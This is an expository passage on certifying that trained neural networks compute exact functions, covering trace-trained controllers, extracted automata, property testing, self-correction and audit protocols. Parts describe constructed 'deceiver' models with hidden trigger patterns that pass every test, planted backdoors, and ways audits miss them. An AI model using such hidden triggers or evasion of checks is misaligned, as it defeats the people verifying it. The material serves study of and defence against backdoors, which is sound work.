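In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov and colleagues train networks without these labels. Each trace shows only the symbol read, the symbol written and the move, like the traces that Papazov and Flammarion analyse. The traces come from hand-written expert agents that work on an unlimited grid.

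The binary-addition expert has 11 states. It erases the last digit of the second number, takes it to a marker below the matching digit of the first number, adds it there and passes on any carry. Then it moves the marker one place left and fetches the next digit.

The trained controller has no list of states. Its memory is a vector h of d numbers, which it updates with a matrix A[x] that depends on the symbol x it has just read:

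h_t = A[x_t] h_(t−1).

Two more matrices, B[x_t] and C[x_t], multiply the old memory h_(t−1) to score every symbol the controller could write and every move it could make. The controller chooses the highest-scoring symbol and move. If the memory vector always has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the controller is exactly a finite automaton. Training starts far from this, with identity matrices for A and zeros for B and C, and uses gradient descent to teach the controller to predict the expert's next action.

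The table shows the most successful controllers for each task. "Length passed" is the length at which the tests stopped.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training input | Trained weights | Length passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits per number | 891 | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits per number | 8,227 | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits per number | 5,280 | 1,000 digits |
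| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits per number | 162,108 | 1,000 digits |
| Simulating Turing machines | 75 | 5 symbols | 4,335 | 500 symbols |

Adding two numbers made of 5,000 nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and the controller had to choose the right symbol and move at each step. The controller in the last row reads a description of a Turing machine from the grid and simulates that machine. It learned from traces of five programs and also passed the tests on five it had never seen.

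Random tests alone would have made the controllers look more reliable than they were. For binary addition, all nine training schedules produced controllers that passed on ten random pairs of 5,000-digit numbers, but only five of the nine also passed on the four pairs in which each number repeats a single digit. For decimal multiplication, only two of nine schedules reached the full length on such structured tests.

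Traces probably explain much of the success. The Neural GPU, an earlier network, learned binary addition from about 200,000 input-output pairs with numbers of up to 20 bits. It could add random numbers of 2,000 bits, but on structured tests like these it succeeded only up to 20 bits. Since the two systems also differ in design and training, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the traces. However, when Papazov and colleagues trained two standard kinds of recurrent network on traces, these also reached the full lengths on both binary tasks, so the unusual controller is not essential.

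### From a trained controller to a proof

No test, however long, can establish whether these controllers are right on all inputs. Papazov and colleagues instead use two methods to extract a small automaton from each controller and prove that it always acts like the expert.

The first method runs the controller on its own and records its memory vectors. It groups vectors that lie within a distance ε of each other, directly or through a chain of neighbours, and treats each group as a state. If the same symbol leads from one group to several others, the method merges those destination groups. If a merged group would have to take two different actions on the same symbol, the method halves ε and starts again. Transitions that never occurred in the recorded runs stay undefined.

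The other method trains a version of the controller in which every column of the matrices is a probability distribution. Further training with a penalty on spread-out distributions pushes nearly all the probability in each column onto one entry. Choosing the largest entry in each column gives an automaton directly. This version could not learn the decimal tasks, even from very small training sets.

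The first method produced automata for all five tasks, and the second produced them for binary addition, binary multiplication and the simulation of Turing machines. Papazov and colleagues prove that all eight automata are equivalent to their experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified them, and a program checks the finite tables in the proofs.

The extracted automata do not have the same states as the experts. The first one for binary addition has 22 states, including its halting state. The proof divides the expert's work into 27 phases, such as looking for the plus sign or passing on a carry, and lists the automaton's possible states in each phase. Each of the proof's 50 local checks then takes a phase, a state and a symbol that can occur there, and confirms that both machines write the same symbol, make the same move and go on to matching phases.

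The local checks are useful only if the 27 phases cover everything that can happen. To show that they do, the proof uses the fact that after k rounds, the number left of the plus sign equals the first number plus the value of the last k digits of the second, and the marker is the only symbol on the row below. This determines what the machine can read next. Induction over the steps then shows that the two machines act identically on numbers of any length. For decimal multiplication, the automaton has 182 states and the proof needs 1,509 local checks.

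The proofs for the two Turing-machine simulators cover every binary Turing machine and every nonempty binary input, although training used only five programs. One simulator fails on the empty input because its automaton has no rule for reading a blank at the first step. The other handles that case.

### Carrying the proof back to the network

The eight proofs are about the extracted automata. Applying them to the trained networks requires assumptions that Papazov and colleagues support with experiments but do not prove.

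The grouping method depends on the assumption that no further run of the network would change the extracted automaton. The evidence for this is that the automaton stops changing as runs are added. For binary addition, it reached its final form by the 4th of 100 runs. For decimal multiplication, it was still changing until shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000 runs. The last 130 runs changed nothing, but that is rather weak evidence about all possible multiplications.

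The assumption for the other method concerns the size of errors. The network's memory should stay close to a vector with a single 1, and the total deviation must never exceed some limit ε. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when the memory is exact, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in a score. The network then always acts like the automaton if

μ > ε + 2ρ.

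A deviation in memory can reduce the lead by at most ε, and rounding can change each of the two competing scores by up to ρ.

The limit is hard to prove because it has to hold at every step of calculations of any length. In the binary adder, the largest entry in each column is at least about 1 − 1.2 × 10^−7, so up to about 1.2 × 10^−7 of the probability could leak away from the right state at each step. At that rate, more than half the probability is guaranteed to stay on the right state for only about 5.8 million steps, even without rounding errors. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers can take over 50 million steps, so the sharpness of the columns does not prove the assumption. The tests at that length do not prove it either, because Papazov and colleagues ran them before the further training that sharpened the columns.

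If the columns contained exact 0s and 1s and the hardware preserved them, the assumption would hold without error. A developer could also run the extracted automaton instead of the network. The proof would then apply directly, though the result would be an ordinary program that training helped to find.

### False controllers that fit every training trace

The training traces do not determine the right algorithm. The 14-state false adder described earlier shows this for binary addition. It replaces the state in which the expert looks for the plus sign with a counter for the digits it has passed. If it reaches a fourth digit, it stops. It produces exactly the expert's trace on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with at most three digits each, counting leading zeros. On 1111 + 1, it stops at the fourth step and leaves the problem unsolved. Papazov and colleagues also build a false multiplier, with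 38 states instead of 32, that fails when the first number has more than five digits.

A small change to the false adder produces the deceivers that traces can't feasibly rule out. The extra states check whether the first number begins with a particular k-bit pattern, instead of counting digits. The machine stops if the whole pattern matches, and at the first mismatch it returns to the expert's normal behaviour. This takes k extra states, and there are 2^k such machines, one for each pattern. Each produces the expert's trace on every input that doesn't begin with its pattern, because on those inputs it differs from the expert only in its internal state, which the traces don't record. A certifier that allows for 40 extra states therefore needs at least 2^40 traces, or about 1.1 trillion, to rule them all out.

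Training does not seem to produce the false controllers that Papazov and colleagues constructed. They trained 12 probability-based controllers with two or three times as many dimensions as the expert has states, more than enough to represent the false adder or multiplier. Ten of the 12 passed the structured tests at full length. Something in the starting point, the controller's design or gradient descent favoured rules that keep working on longer inputs.

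This is some evidence that the hypotheses training produces are much easier to certify than the whole class, but it is limited. The two other controllers failed for reasons nobody has identified, and so did many of the smaller ones. The false controllers also need special machinery for stopping early, which nothing in training encourages, but an attacker could add it to a correct controller by hand.

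Training can also destroy an exact solution. György and colleagues describe an experiment by Van den Broeck in which a Transformer began with weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, but could lose that solution when trained further on examples of the problem. They explain this using the task of comparing two numbers. On that task, gradient descent on the usual loss favors the rule that separates the training examples by the widest margin, which is wrong on some inputs unless the examples are very numerous or carefully chosen.

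### Written reasoning as a trace

A language model that writes out its reasoning also produces something like a trace. A certifier can check every line of a written addition, including the carries. The certifier learns about the model's computation from this check only if the model used the written steps to reach its answer, a property researchers call *faithfulness*.

In one respect, written reasoning shows more than the traces of a grid agent. A standard language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the text so far, the fixed weights and perhaps chance. The model carries no memory between tokens that the text does not determine.

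Each step in a trace can depend on the whole prompt and everything the model has written so far. When the model writes the next digit of a sum, it can use the carry it has just written, but it can also ignore that carry, even if it is correct, and work out the digit from the original numbers or respond to a pattern elsewhere in the prompt. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 different problems, and a single step could behave differently on any of them, so checking the eight combinations of two bits and a carry proves nothing about the remaining problems.

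A certifier can test for this by changing a written carry and letting the model continue. If the model uses its carries, the next digit should change accordingly. If the digit stays the same, the model probably didn't compute it from the written carry. But this test also covers only chosen inputs, and a deceiver could follow its written steps everywhere except in its trigger block, so even a perfect score would not rule out a hidden deviation. Faithfulness measurements can support a claim about how often a model uses its written steps on inputs like those tested.

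Results on arithmetic also suggest that training on written steps does not reliably teach a Transformer to apply one rule everywhere. Papazov and colleagues report that even with written working and specially designed inputs, Transformers handle numbers only about two to seven times as long as those in training before their accuracy falls quickly. Cho and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to 10 digits each. On problems of up to 20 by 15 digits, the median share of completely correct responses, including the working, was at least 78.55%. A model that always found the right digits and applied the right local rule would not get worse as the numbers got longer.

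Trained models show a similar weakness on logic problems. György and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues on Transformers that were large enough to represent the exact solution to a simple reasoning task. The trained models were perfect on new problems from the training distribution but did no better than guessing on problems from a different one. If they had learned the rules of deduction, the change of distribution would have made no difference.

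A developer can make the missing assumption true by controlling the model's input. An ordinary program could give the model just two decimal digits and a carry, record the sum digit and new carry, and start a fresh conversation for the next position. With a fixed prompt and no randomness in the answers, the model has only 200 possible inputs. If it gets all 200 right, the combined system adds numbers of any length correctly, however the model arrives at each answer. Fresh memory plays the same role in recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreters. This approach works for tasks that somebody already knows how to break into small independent steps, and the guarantee is lost if the model also receives the rest of the problem.

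## Weaker guarantees that few queries can give

Few tasks divide into 200 separate cases as neatly as decimal addition. For most tasks, a certifier with a limited number of queries needs a weaker goal than proving the whole model exactly correct. It can establish that the model is close to a function of the right kind, correct the model's answers from outside, check each answer as it arrives, or verify a claim about average behaviour.

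### Testing for linearity

*Property testing* relaxes the question of whether a function has some property. A tester must, with probability at least 2/3, accept a function that has the property and reject one that is far from having it. A function is far if it differs from every function with the property on more than a chosen fraction of inputs. The tester may accept or reject any other function.

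The classic example is Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's 1990 test of whether a function f from n bits to one bit is *linear*, which here means that f is a parity function. Let x + y be the string with a 1 wherever exactly one of x and y has a 1, and add output bits in the same way. Then f is linear exactly when f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. The test picks x and y at random, queries f at x, y and x + y, and accepts if the equation holds. It needs no trusted oracle, because it compares f's answers only with each other.

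A linear function always passes. For any other function f, let δ be the fraction of inputs on which f differs from the nearest linear function. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof that each round rejects f with probability at least δ. For each of the 2^n linear functions (the parities), take the share of inputs on which f agrees with it, minus the share on which it disagrees. The probability of passing is ½ plus half the sum of the cubes of these numbers. Because their squares add up to 1, the sum of their cubes is at most the largest of the numbers, which is 1 − 2δ. So f passes with probability at most 1 − δ.

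A function that is wrong at only one input nevertheless passes almost every time. A round can fail only if f is wrong at x, y or x + y. Each of these inputs is uniformly random, so a round fails with probability at most 3δ. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, proves a lower bound of 3δ − 6δ² on this probability, which is exact if f is wrong only at one input other than the all-zero string. For such an f with 64-bit inputs, each round fails with probability about 1.6 × 10^−19, so a billion rounds have a one in six billion chance of finding the error.

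Larger deviations take few queries to find. If δ is at least 1%, 155 rounds of the linearity test reject f with 99% probability, whatever the length of the input. But a function that passes may be close to the wrong parity function. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, so a function within 1% of the wrong one disagrees with the target on at least 49%. Seven random comparisons with the oracle detect this with more than 99% probability. Without the linearity test, detecting a 1% deviation with 99% probability would take 459 oracle answers.

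### Testing a network through its weights

A tester can also read a network's weights instead of its answers. In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) do this for ReLU networks with n input bits, one hidden layer of m units and one yes/no output. Each query reveals one weight. They call a network (ε, δ)-far from a target if it would still differ from the target on more than a fraction δ of inputs after any change to at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer.

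For the target "always 0", their tester picks some input bits and hidden units at random and reads the weights that connect them. It lowers the output of this small network slightly and rejects if some input still produces a 1. The number of weights it reads is on the order of ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶, where λ is the permitted probability of a wrong verdict. This number does not depend on the size of the full network, although deciding exactly whether such a network always returns 0 is NP-hard. The result requires δ to be at least e^(−n/16). Czumaj and Sohler extend the result to any constant number of layers.

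Reading weights can reveal faults that random inputs miss. In one example, a network's input bits include a group of 20,000 and a group of 40,000. The network returns 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many ones as the second. A random input produces a 1 with probability below 10^−1000, but the weights responsible for this rare output are common enough that a random sample of weights would include many of them.

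However, the constants are too large for practical use. With ε and λ both at 0.1, the proof uses samples of about 480 million input bits and 49 trillion hidden units, so the tester would read the whole of any real network. The number of queries also depends on network size under stricter requirements. A tester that never rejects a correct network must read on the order of m weights. If the inputs come from an unknown distribution instead of being uniformly random, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n.

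Passing this test is weak evidence against hidden deviations. If a single hidden unit causes the deviation, setting that unit's output weight to 0 removes the deviation, so the network counts as close to the target whenever ε is at least 1/m. The tester may therefore accept the network, however many inputs the unit affects. Czumaj and Sohler also show that this notion of closeness is loose. With 10,000 input bits, changing about 5% of the weights in each layer can turn any such network into one that agrees on 99% of inputs with either the constant 0 function or the OR of the input bits.

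### Correcting answers without finding the error

For linear functions, a certifier can make rare errors harmless without knowing where they are. Suppose f differs from a linear function h on a fraction δ of inputs. To compute h(x), choose a random string r and output f(x + r) + f(r). The result is right with probability at least 1 − 2δ for every x, including those on which f itself is wrong:

1. Since r is uniformly random, f(r) differs from h(r) with probability δ.
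2. For any fixed x, the string x + r is also uniformly random, so f(x + r) differs from h(x + r) with probability δ.
3. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, both values are right. Their sum is then h(x + r) + h(r) = h(x), because adding r twice cancels it.

If δ is 1%, a majority vote over 11 choices of r takes 22 queries and is wrong less than once in 30 million times.

The next table combines this with the linearity test. The model computes a parity function of 64 bits but gives the opposite answer whenever t chosen bits match a pattern containing at least one 1.

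| Pattern length (t) | Share of inputs affected | Test rounds for a 99% chance of detection | Chance that one corrected answer is wrong when the pattern is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 26 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1,570 | 1 in 512 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1.6 million | 1 in 524,288 |
| 64 | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | 2.8 × 10^19 | 1 in 9.2 × 10^18 |

The longer the pattern, the harder the deviation is to detect and the less it affects corrected answers. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore paired testing with correction. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes this as first testing a program and then correcting it if it passes.

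Correction leaves the deviation in the model, so anyone who queries the model directly can still trigger it. Correction also fails against an attacker who can predict r, because the attacker can choose x so that x + r contains the pattern. The model must be a fixed function, because one whose answers depend on earlier queries could answer the two parts inconsistently.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to *backdoors*, deviations that an attacker plants in a model. Earlier work had shown that a defender cannot detect some backdoors without breaking standard cryptography. Correction works even against these because it relies on the structure of the right answers, not on inspecting the model.

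*Randomized smoothing*, a common defence against small manipulations of an input, queries the model at points near that input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model throughout that neighbourhood. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues instead corrects the model's output by querying random points that look like ordinary inputs, where a model with good average accuracy is usually right. It guarantees that the corrected output is essentially what an independently produced clean model would give. This removes the attacker's influence, but not the errors that a clean model would make.

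### Why most specifications can't be corrected this way

Self-correction requires that the right answer at any input follow from the right answers at random inputs. Linear functions and low-degree polynomials have this property. For a polynomial of degree d over a large enough finite field, the values at the d + 1 points x + r, x + 2r, …, x + (d + 1)r determine the value at x. When r is random, each point is random on its own, so the result is right with probability at least 1 − (d + 1)δ. Goldwasser and colleagues also cover real-valued tasks whose answers are close to linear or polynomial, and yes/no functions built from a few parity functions that each have substantial weight. The last group includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits.

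Number comparison lacks this structure. A model that computes "greater than" is exactly right for that specification and, because ties are rare, almost always right for "greater than or equal". A corrector that uses only the model's answers can't be right for both. Parity functions avoid this ambiguity because any two of them disagree on half of all inputs. Many other specifications have no known relation between answers. One of Goldwasser and colleagues' examples is a model that screens tax returns for fraud, and it's hard to see how verdicts on random returns could determine the right verdict on a particular one.

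Even when such a relation exists, the queries have to be random in the right way. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a program that adds and subtracts modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the corrector picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. All three calls are right in the same trial more than half the time, so a majority vote over repeated trials works.

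Suppose instead that the program is wrong whenever the first number is 37. To compute 37 + y, the corrector first calls the program on 37 + u, which gives a wrong answer for every u, so the corrector fails even though the error affects only one input in n. Randomising both numbers would avoid this, but the corrector would then need its own reliable way of adding.

### Checking one answer at a time

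In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *program checkers*, which decide whether a program's answer to one input is right. A checker may also run the program on other inputs. It must accept with high probability if the program is right everywhere, and reject with high probability if the answer in question is wrong. The checker also has to be simpler than any known way of computing the answer, since otherwise it could replace the program.

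Rūsiņš Freivalds's check for matrix multiplication takes much less computation than recomputing the product. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds's check picks a random vector v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv, which takes at most three million. If C is wrong, some row of C − AB has a non-zero entry. Two vectors that differ only in the matching entry give different results for that row, so at least one of them reveals the error. At least half of all vectors therefore reveal it, and a wrong product passes the check for 20 independently chosen vectors with a probability of at most one in a million.

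Some answers are harder to check because they come with no obvious proof. Suppose a program reports that no relabelling makes two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) identical. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to test whether the shuffled graph matches the first graph. If the two graphs are different, a correct program's answers always identify the checker's pick. If they are the same up to relabelling, the shuffled graph contains no information about the pick, so the program's answer agrees with it only half the time.

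With a checker, it doesn't matter how rare a trigger is, because the checker examines each input as it is used. The model may still contain any number of deviations, but when one occurs, the user almost always gets a rejection instead of a wrong answer. That is enough when a missing answer does no harm, but it doesn't help a system that must answer in time, such as a controller in a moving car.

Training can also teach a model to supply a proof with each answer, an approach that Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues develop in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. For example, to prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, a model can point out that 53 divides both numbers and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides their difference, so none can be larger than 53. The verifier only has to check short arithmetic. How often the model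 produces a valid proof is an average over inputs, but the protection against false answers holds for every input and every model.

When a model writes a computer program, a single formal proof can cover all of the program's inputs. The model can write the proof too, because a separate program checks it, so accepting the proof doesn't require trusting its author. Writing such proofs by hand is slow. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years.

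Each proof covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size doesn't rule out such crashes on larger inputs, or wrong results on inputs of any size. A mistake in the formal statement or the proof checker could also hide deviations. The proof doesn't certify the model that wrote the program, so each new program needs its own proof.

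### An untrusted prover

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited resources that a claim is true. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies this to audits, with the model's owner as prover and an auditor as verifier. The owner claims that the model's outputs satisfy a yes/no rule, such as "the answer is correct", at a certain rate. Both sides can sample inputs, run the model and apply the rule, but neither needs a full description of the input distribution. The auditor is protected even if a dishonest owner knows everything about the model and the distribution and has unlimited computing power.

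The simplest version is a spot check. Suppose the owner claims a rate of 60%, but the true rate is 58%.

1. The auditor chooses 40,000 random inputs.
2. The owner evaluates the model on all of them and sends the results. If 58% of the outputs satisfy the rule, the owner has to falsify 800 results to report 60%.
3. The auditor picks 228 of the 40,000 inputs at random and evaluates them independently. The chance that at least one falsified result is among them is about 99%.

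An auditor working alone would need about 13,000 evaluations to distinguish 58% from 60% with similar confidence. Let g be the gap between the largest error in the claim that the auditor must accept and the smallest that it must reject. When the owner takes part, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g evaluations and an honest owner needs on the order of 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be substantially lower. They also give a multi-round version in which the owner sends far less data.

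The savings depend on where the inputs come from. If they come from a real population, the auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² of them, even though it evaluates only a few. If a public program generates them, the auditor only has to generate the ones it checks. A lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model can then determine a shared test set. The owner runs the model on this set once, and any number of auditors can check the results. But their certificates describe the model's behavior on the generated inputs, and real users may send different ones.

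The owner and auditor may also judge outputs differently, for example when people decide whether an answer is harmful. If their yes/no judgments differ on at most a fraction ρ of outputs, the method works as long as g is more than 2ρ. If they disagree on 1% of outputs, it can detect only false claims that are off by more than 2 percentage points.

The auditor certifies an average, so any deviation that changes the rate by less than the tolerance can remain. Larger deviations can remain too if the owner reports the resulting error rate honestly, because the auditor doesn't certify which inputs the errors affect. A model with a certified accuracy of 99% may fail on every input that contains a certain trigger, and an attacker can send only those inputs. The owner could also swap the model after the audit.

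No prover can extend this method to exact correctness if the auditor can only query the model, because the owner of a deceiver can send the same messages that an honest owner would send about a correct model. The auditor then detects the deceiver only if one of its queries hits an error, which is no more likely than without a prover. Couteau and colleagues use the same kind of imitation to prove that the auditor needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations.

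An auditor who also has the weights can get more help from a prover. In 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found an interactive proof that a logical formula has no solution. If the network has finite precision and the target is given as a program, the claim that no input makes them differ can be written as the claim that such a formula has no solution. The auditor's work grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, even if the prover is dishonest. But an honest prover may need exponential time to produce the proof, so this method is useful only to an auditor who can find someone able to do that much computation.

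## The errors that trained models leave behind

The exponential lower bounds cover every function that an architecture can compute, including any that training would never produce. If training produced only a small part of that class, a certifier could ignore the rest and might need far fewer tests. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 450 Transformers to recognise correct binary sums and recorded where the models still failed.

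### Addition models that passed every check

There were 150 models each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. Each model had four layers and about 205,000 parameters. For every pair of numbers, the data contained the correct sum and every wrong sum that differs from it in one bit. A quarter of the number pairs were held out of training for a final test.

The models learned from yes/no labels and from the intermediate results for each column, including the carry and the correct digit. They had to work out the sum without seeing the proposed one, then compare the two, which should favour the ordinary method of addition. In the final test they received only the two numbers and the proposed sum.

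Every 500 training steps, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis ran each model on two fixed sets of examples, one from the training pairs and one from the validation pairs. They accepted a model only if it made no mistake on either. For 12-bit numbers, that meant 560,000 correct answers out of 560,000. The held-out test then found these errors:

| Bits per number | Held-out examples | Faulty models out of 150 | Median errors per faulty model | Range |
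|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 1 to 29 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 1 to 292 |

At 12 bits, a faulty model with the median number of errors is wrong on about one test example in 3.8 million. If errors are equally common among the validation pairs, such a model has a better than 90% chance of passing the validation check. Repeated checking raises the chance further, since a model that fails is checked again on the same examples 500 steps later. For this reason, Angluin's random substitute for an equivalence oracle uses larger samples in later rounds.

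The rise from 1 faulty model to 44 partly reflects thinner coverage. The check covers 44% of the training pairs at 8 bits but only 0.17% at 12 bits. A full schedule of 80,000 updates would go through the 8-bit training data about 90 times but cover only a quarter of the 12-bit data. For 32-bit numbers, the share checked and the share used in training would both be practically zero.

### Errors on different inputs

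At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models err on the same test example, so the shortest test list that exposes them all has ten examples. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty models share no errors with one another, and 40 examples are enough to expose all 44. The constructed deceivers also had disjoint errors, but here the errors come from training and nobody inserted a trigger.

Choosing the ten examples requires knowing where each model fails. A certifier that samples uniformly from the 10-bit test set needs 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7% of the set, for a 95% chance of finding an error in each of the ten models. The sample must be this large mostly because one model has only a single error, which a sample of half the test set has an even chance of containing. For a model with five errors, about 1.4 million examples give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

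The targeted test described earlier, with four inputs per pair of numbers, reduces the 10-bit test set to 1,048,576 examples. Some models err on only one of these, so a certifier that picks examples at random still has to run about a million to be 95% sure of exposing every model that errs on the reduced set.

The lack of overlap at 10 bits is consistent with chance. If the ten models' 72 errors fell at random among 3.1 million examples, fewer than one experiment in a thousand would have two models sharing an error. At 12 bits, random errors would on average give well under one pair of models with an error in common, but there were at least four such pairs. Some sums seem to be harder for several models, which a certifier could exploit if it knew what those sums had in common.

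Large language models share many more of their mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how 15 open-weight models judged whether statements were true. When the researchers used one simple method to read these judgements from the models' internal activations, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more highly correlated errors.

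Shared mistakes make a test list more reusable, because an example that exposes an error in one model may well expose one in the next. They also make a second model a poor substitute for the trusted oracle. Suppose two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false statement 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.26, the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use gives 2.2%.

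These language models get several per cent of statements wrong, while the addition models get only a few examples in a million wrong. Models that share common mistakes may not share the rare ones that remain after heavy testing.

The addition experiment also covers only one task and small models, and the models counted as exact were shown to be exact only on the held-out set. At 12 bits, that set contains one in 2,300 of the 137 billion possible inputs, and every wrong sum in it differs from the correct sum by a single bit. The figure of 40 examples can't exceed the number of faulty models found, so it doesn't show how long the list would become with more models or longer numbers.

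### A perfect score and a missing answer

Transformer Programs are Transformers whose restricted architecture lets software translate the trained network into readable Python code. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained them on nine small tasks in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. In one task, the model replaces each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1.

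One model got every answer right in its sampled test, but when given seven 4s, it output 6 at every position. The extracted code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but could not output 7, because its list of possible answers came from the training data, where no example had required a 7.

Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42 of them: all 6 lists in which one value occurs seven times, and 36 of the 216 in which one value occurs six times. This model could answer 6, so a missing answer explains only some of its errors. A random test of 2,000 lists from this domain would have a 78% chance of missing all 42.

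These errors are much easier to guess than those of the addition models, because they all lie at the extreme end of the input range. A tester who thought to try seven equal values would need only one list to find an error.

The repair was to add many examples with counts of six and seven and retrain the whole model. Five models with different random seeds then answered all 335,922 lists correctly. The same approach did badly on a sorting task with 19,530 possible inputs:

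| Training data for sorting | Errors of the five models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 45% lists with many repeats | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| 30% lists with many repeats | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 30% difficult lists, more variety kept | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
| 50% difficult lists, more variety kept | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

The 45% recipe corrected the errors it targeted, on lists of six equal values, but produced more errors elsewhere, apparently because the repeated examples displaced varied ones from the training data. One of about 30 retraining runs produced a model without errors, while another model from the same recipe had 68. The theory of equivalence queries doesn't establish whether retraining on counterexamples makes steady progress. In these two tasks, retraining succeeded once, in a single round, and otherwise often made the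 model worse.

Exhaustive checks were possible because the inputs were short. On a related counting task, a solver took about 100 minutes to verify a model on lists of six values and did not finish within eight hours on lists of seven. Running the model on all 279,936 lists of seven values settled that case. Readable code can also be hard to understand fully. Two programs that rank values by frequency are each more than 2,000 lines long, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular wrong answers but did not recover the complete algorithm.

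### What a preference for simple functions excludes

Some observations suggest that training is selective. For example, training did not produce the false controllers that fit every trace in the grid-agent experiments. Researchers often attribute such results to a bias towards simple functions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this bias for yes/no functions of seven bits, of which there are 2^128, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They gave networks random weights and recorded which functions resulted. In a typical network, the probability of a particular function roughly halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so overall the network produces complex functions about as often as simple ones.

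Networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, starting from 1,000 sets of random weights, arrived at many different functions that fit the training data. The most common one was typically simpler than the target.

A rough calculation applies this to deceivers. Describing a deceiver takes t more bits than describing the target, because its trigger pattern must be specified. If the probability halves with each added bit, each deceiver is about 2^t times less likely than the target. But there are 2^t deceivers, so together they are about as likely as the target. The calculation leaves out the fixed number of bits needed to describe the trigger mechanism, which makes deceivers less likely, and anything that gradient descent adds. It still shows that a bias can make each deceiver extremely improbable while deceivers as a group remain too likely to ignore.

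A simple function can also be wrong. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) connects Transformers' failure to learn some functions from noisy inputs to their preference for simple ones. A function that is simple overall can still have isolated spikes where it is wrong, and a hidden deviation could be one of them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the observation that a network that fits all its training data can learn a simple function with spikes added to it.

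Another measure of the bias is an effective number of hypotheses. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a learner that keeps trying random weights until the network fits the data. If random weights compute the target with probability p, this learner tries about 1/p functions, as if choosing from a class of that size. With p = 2^−100, about 74 million random examples would be enough for 99% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million.

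That is a PAC guarantee, and it does not carry over to exact certification. A class of 2^100 functions can contain 2^100 − 1 deceivers with disjoint errors. A certifier also needs to know which functions belong to the effective class, and p gives only its size.

### The price of generality

György and colleagues prove that *symmetric* learners, which include some common training methods, cannot favour the target over certain close alternatives. A learner is symmetric under a transformation if transforming its training data transforms the function it learns in the same way. For example, flipping every training label makes many networks learn exactly the opposite answers, because their random starting weights favour neither answer.

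The theorem concerns the functions obtained from a target h by applying each transformation under which both the learner and the input distribution are symmetric. If p is the smallest share of inputs on which h differs from one of these functions, the earlier bound of 1/(2p) random examples holds for learning h itself, not just for some function in the class.

Comparing two numbers is an example. Swapping the numbers in "left is greater than or equal to right" gives "right is greater than or equal to left", and flipping the answers then gives "left is greater than right". An ordinary feed-forward network trained by gradient descent is symmetric under both changes, so it has no built-in preference between "greater than or equal to" and "greater than". These two rules differ only on ties, so the bound for 32-bit numbers is again about 2.1 billion random examples.

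Transformers distinguish the positions of their inputs, so swapping the numbers doesn't work for them. But they initially treat the symbols 0 and 1 alike. Exchanging all 0s and 1s reverses the order of any two numbers, and then flipping the answers gives the same pair of rules.

If the learner is symmetric and its training data contained no ties, a certifier therefore can't exclude "greater than" from H on the grounds that training prefers the correct rule. More generally, H has to include every such mirror image of the target that fits the training data.

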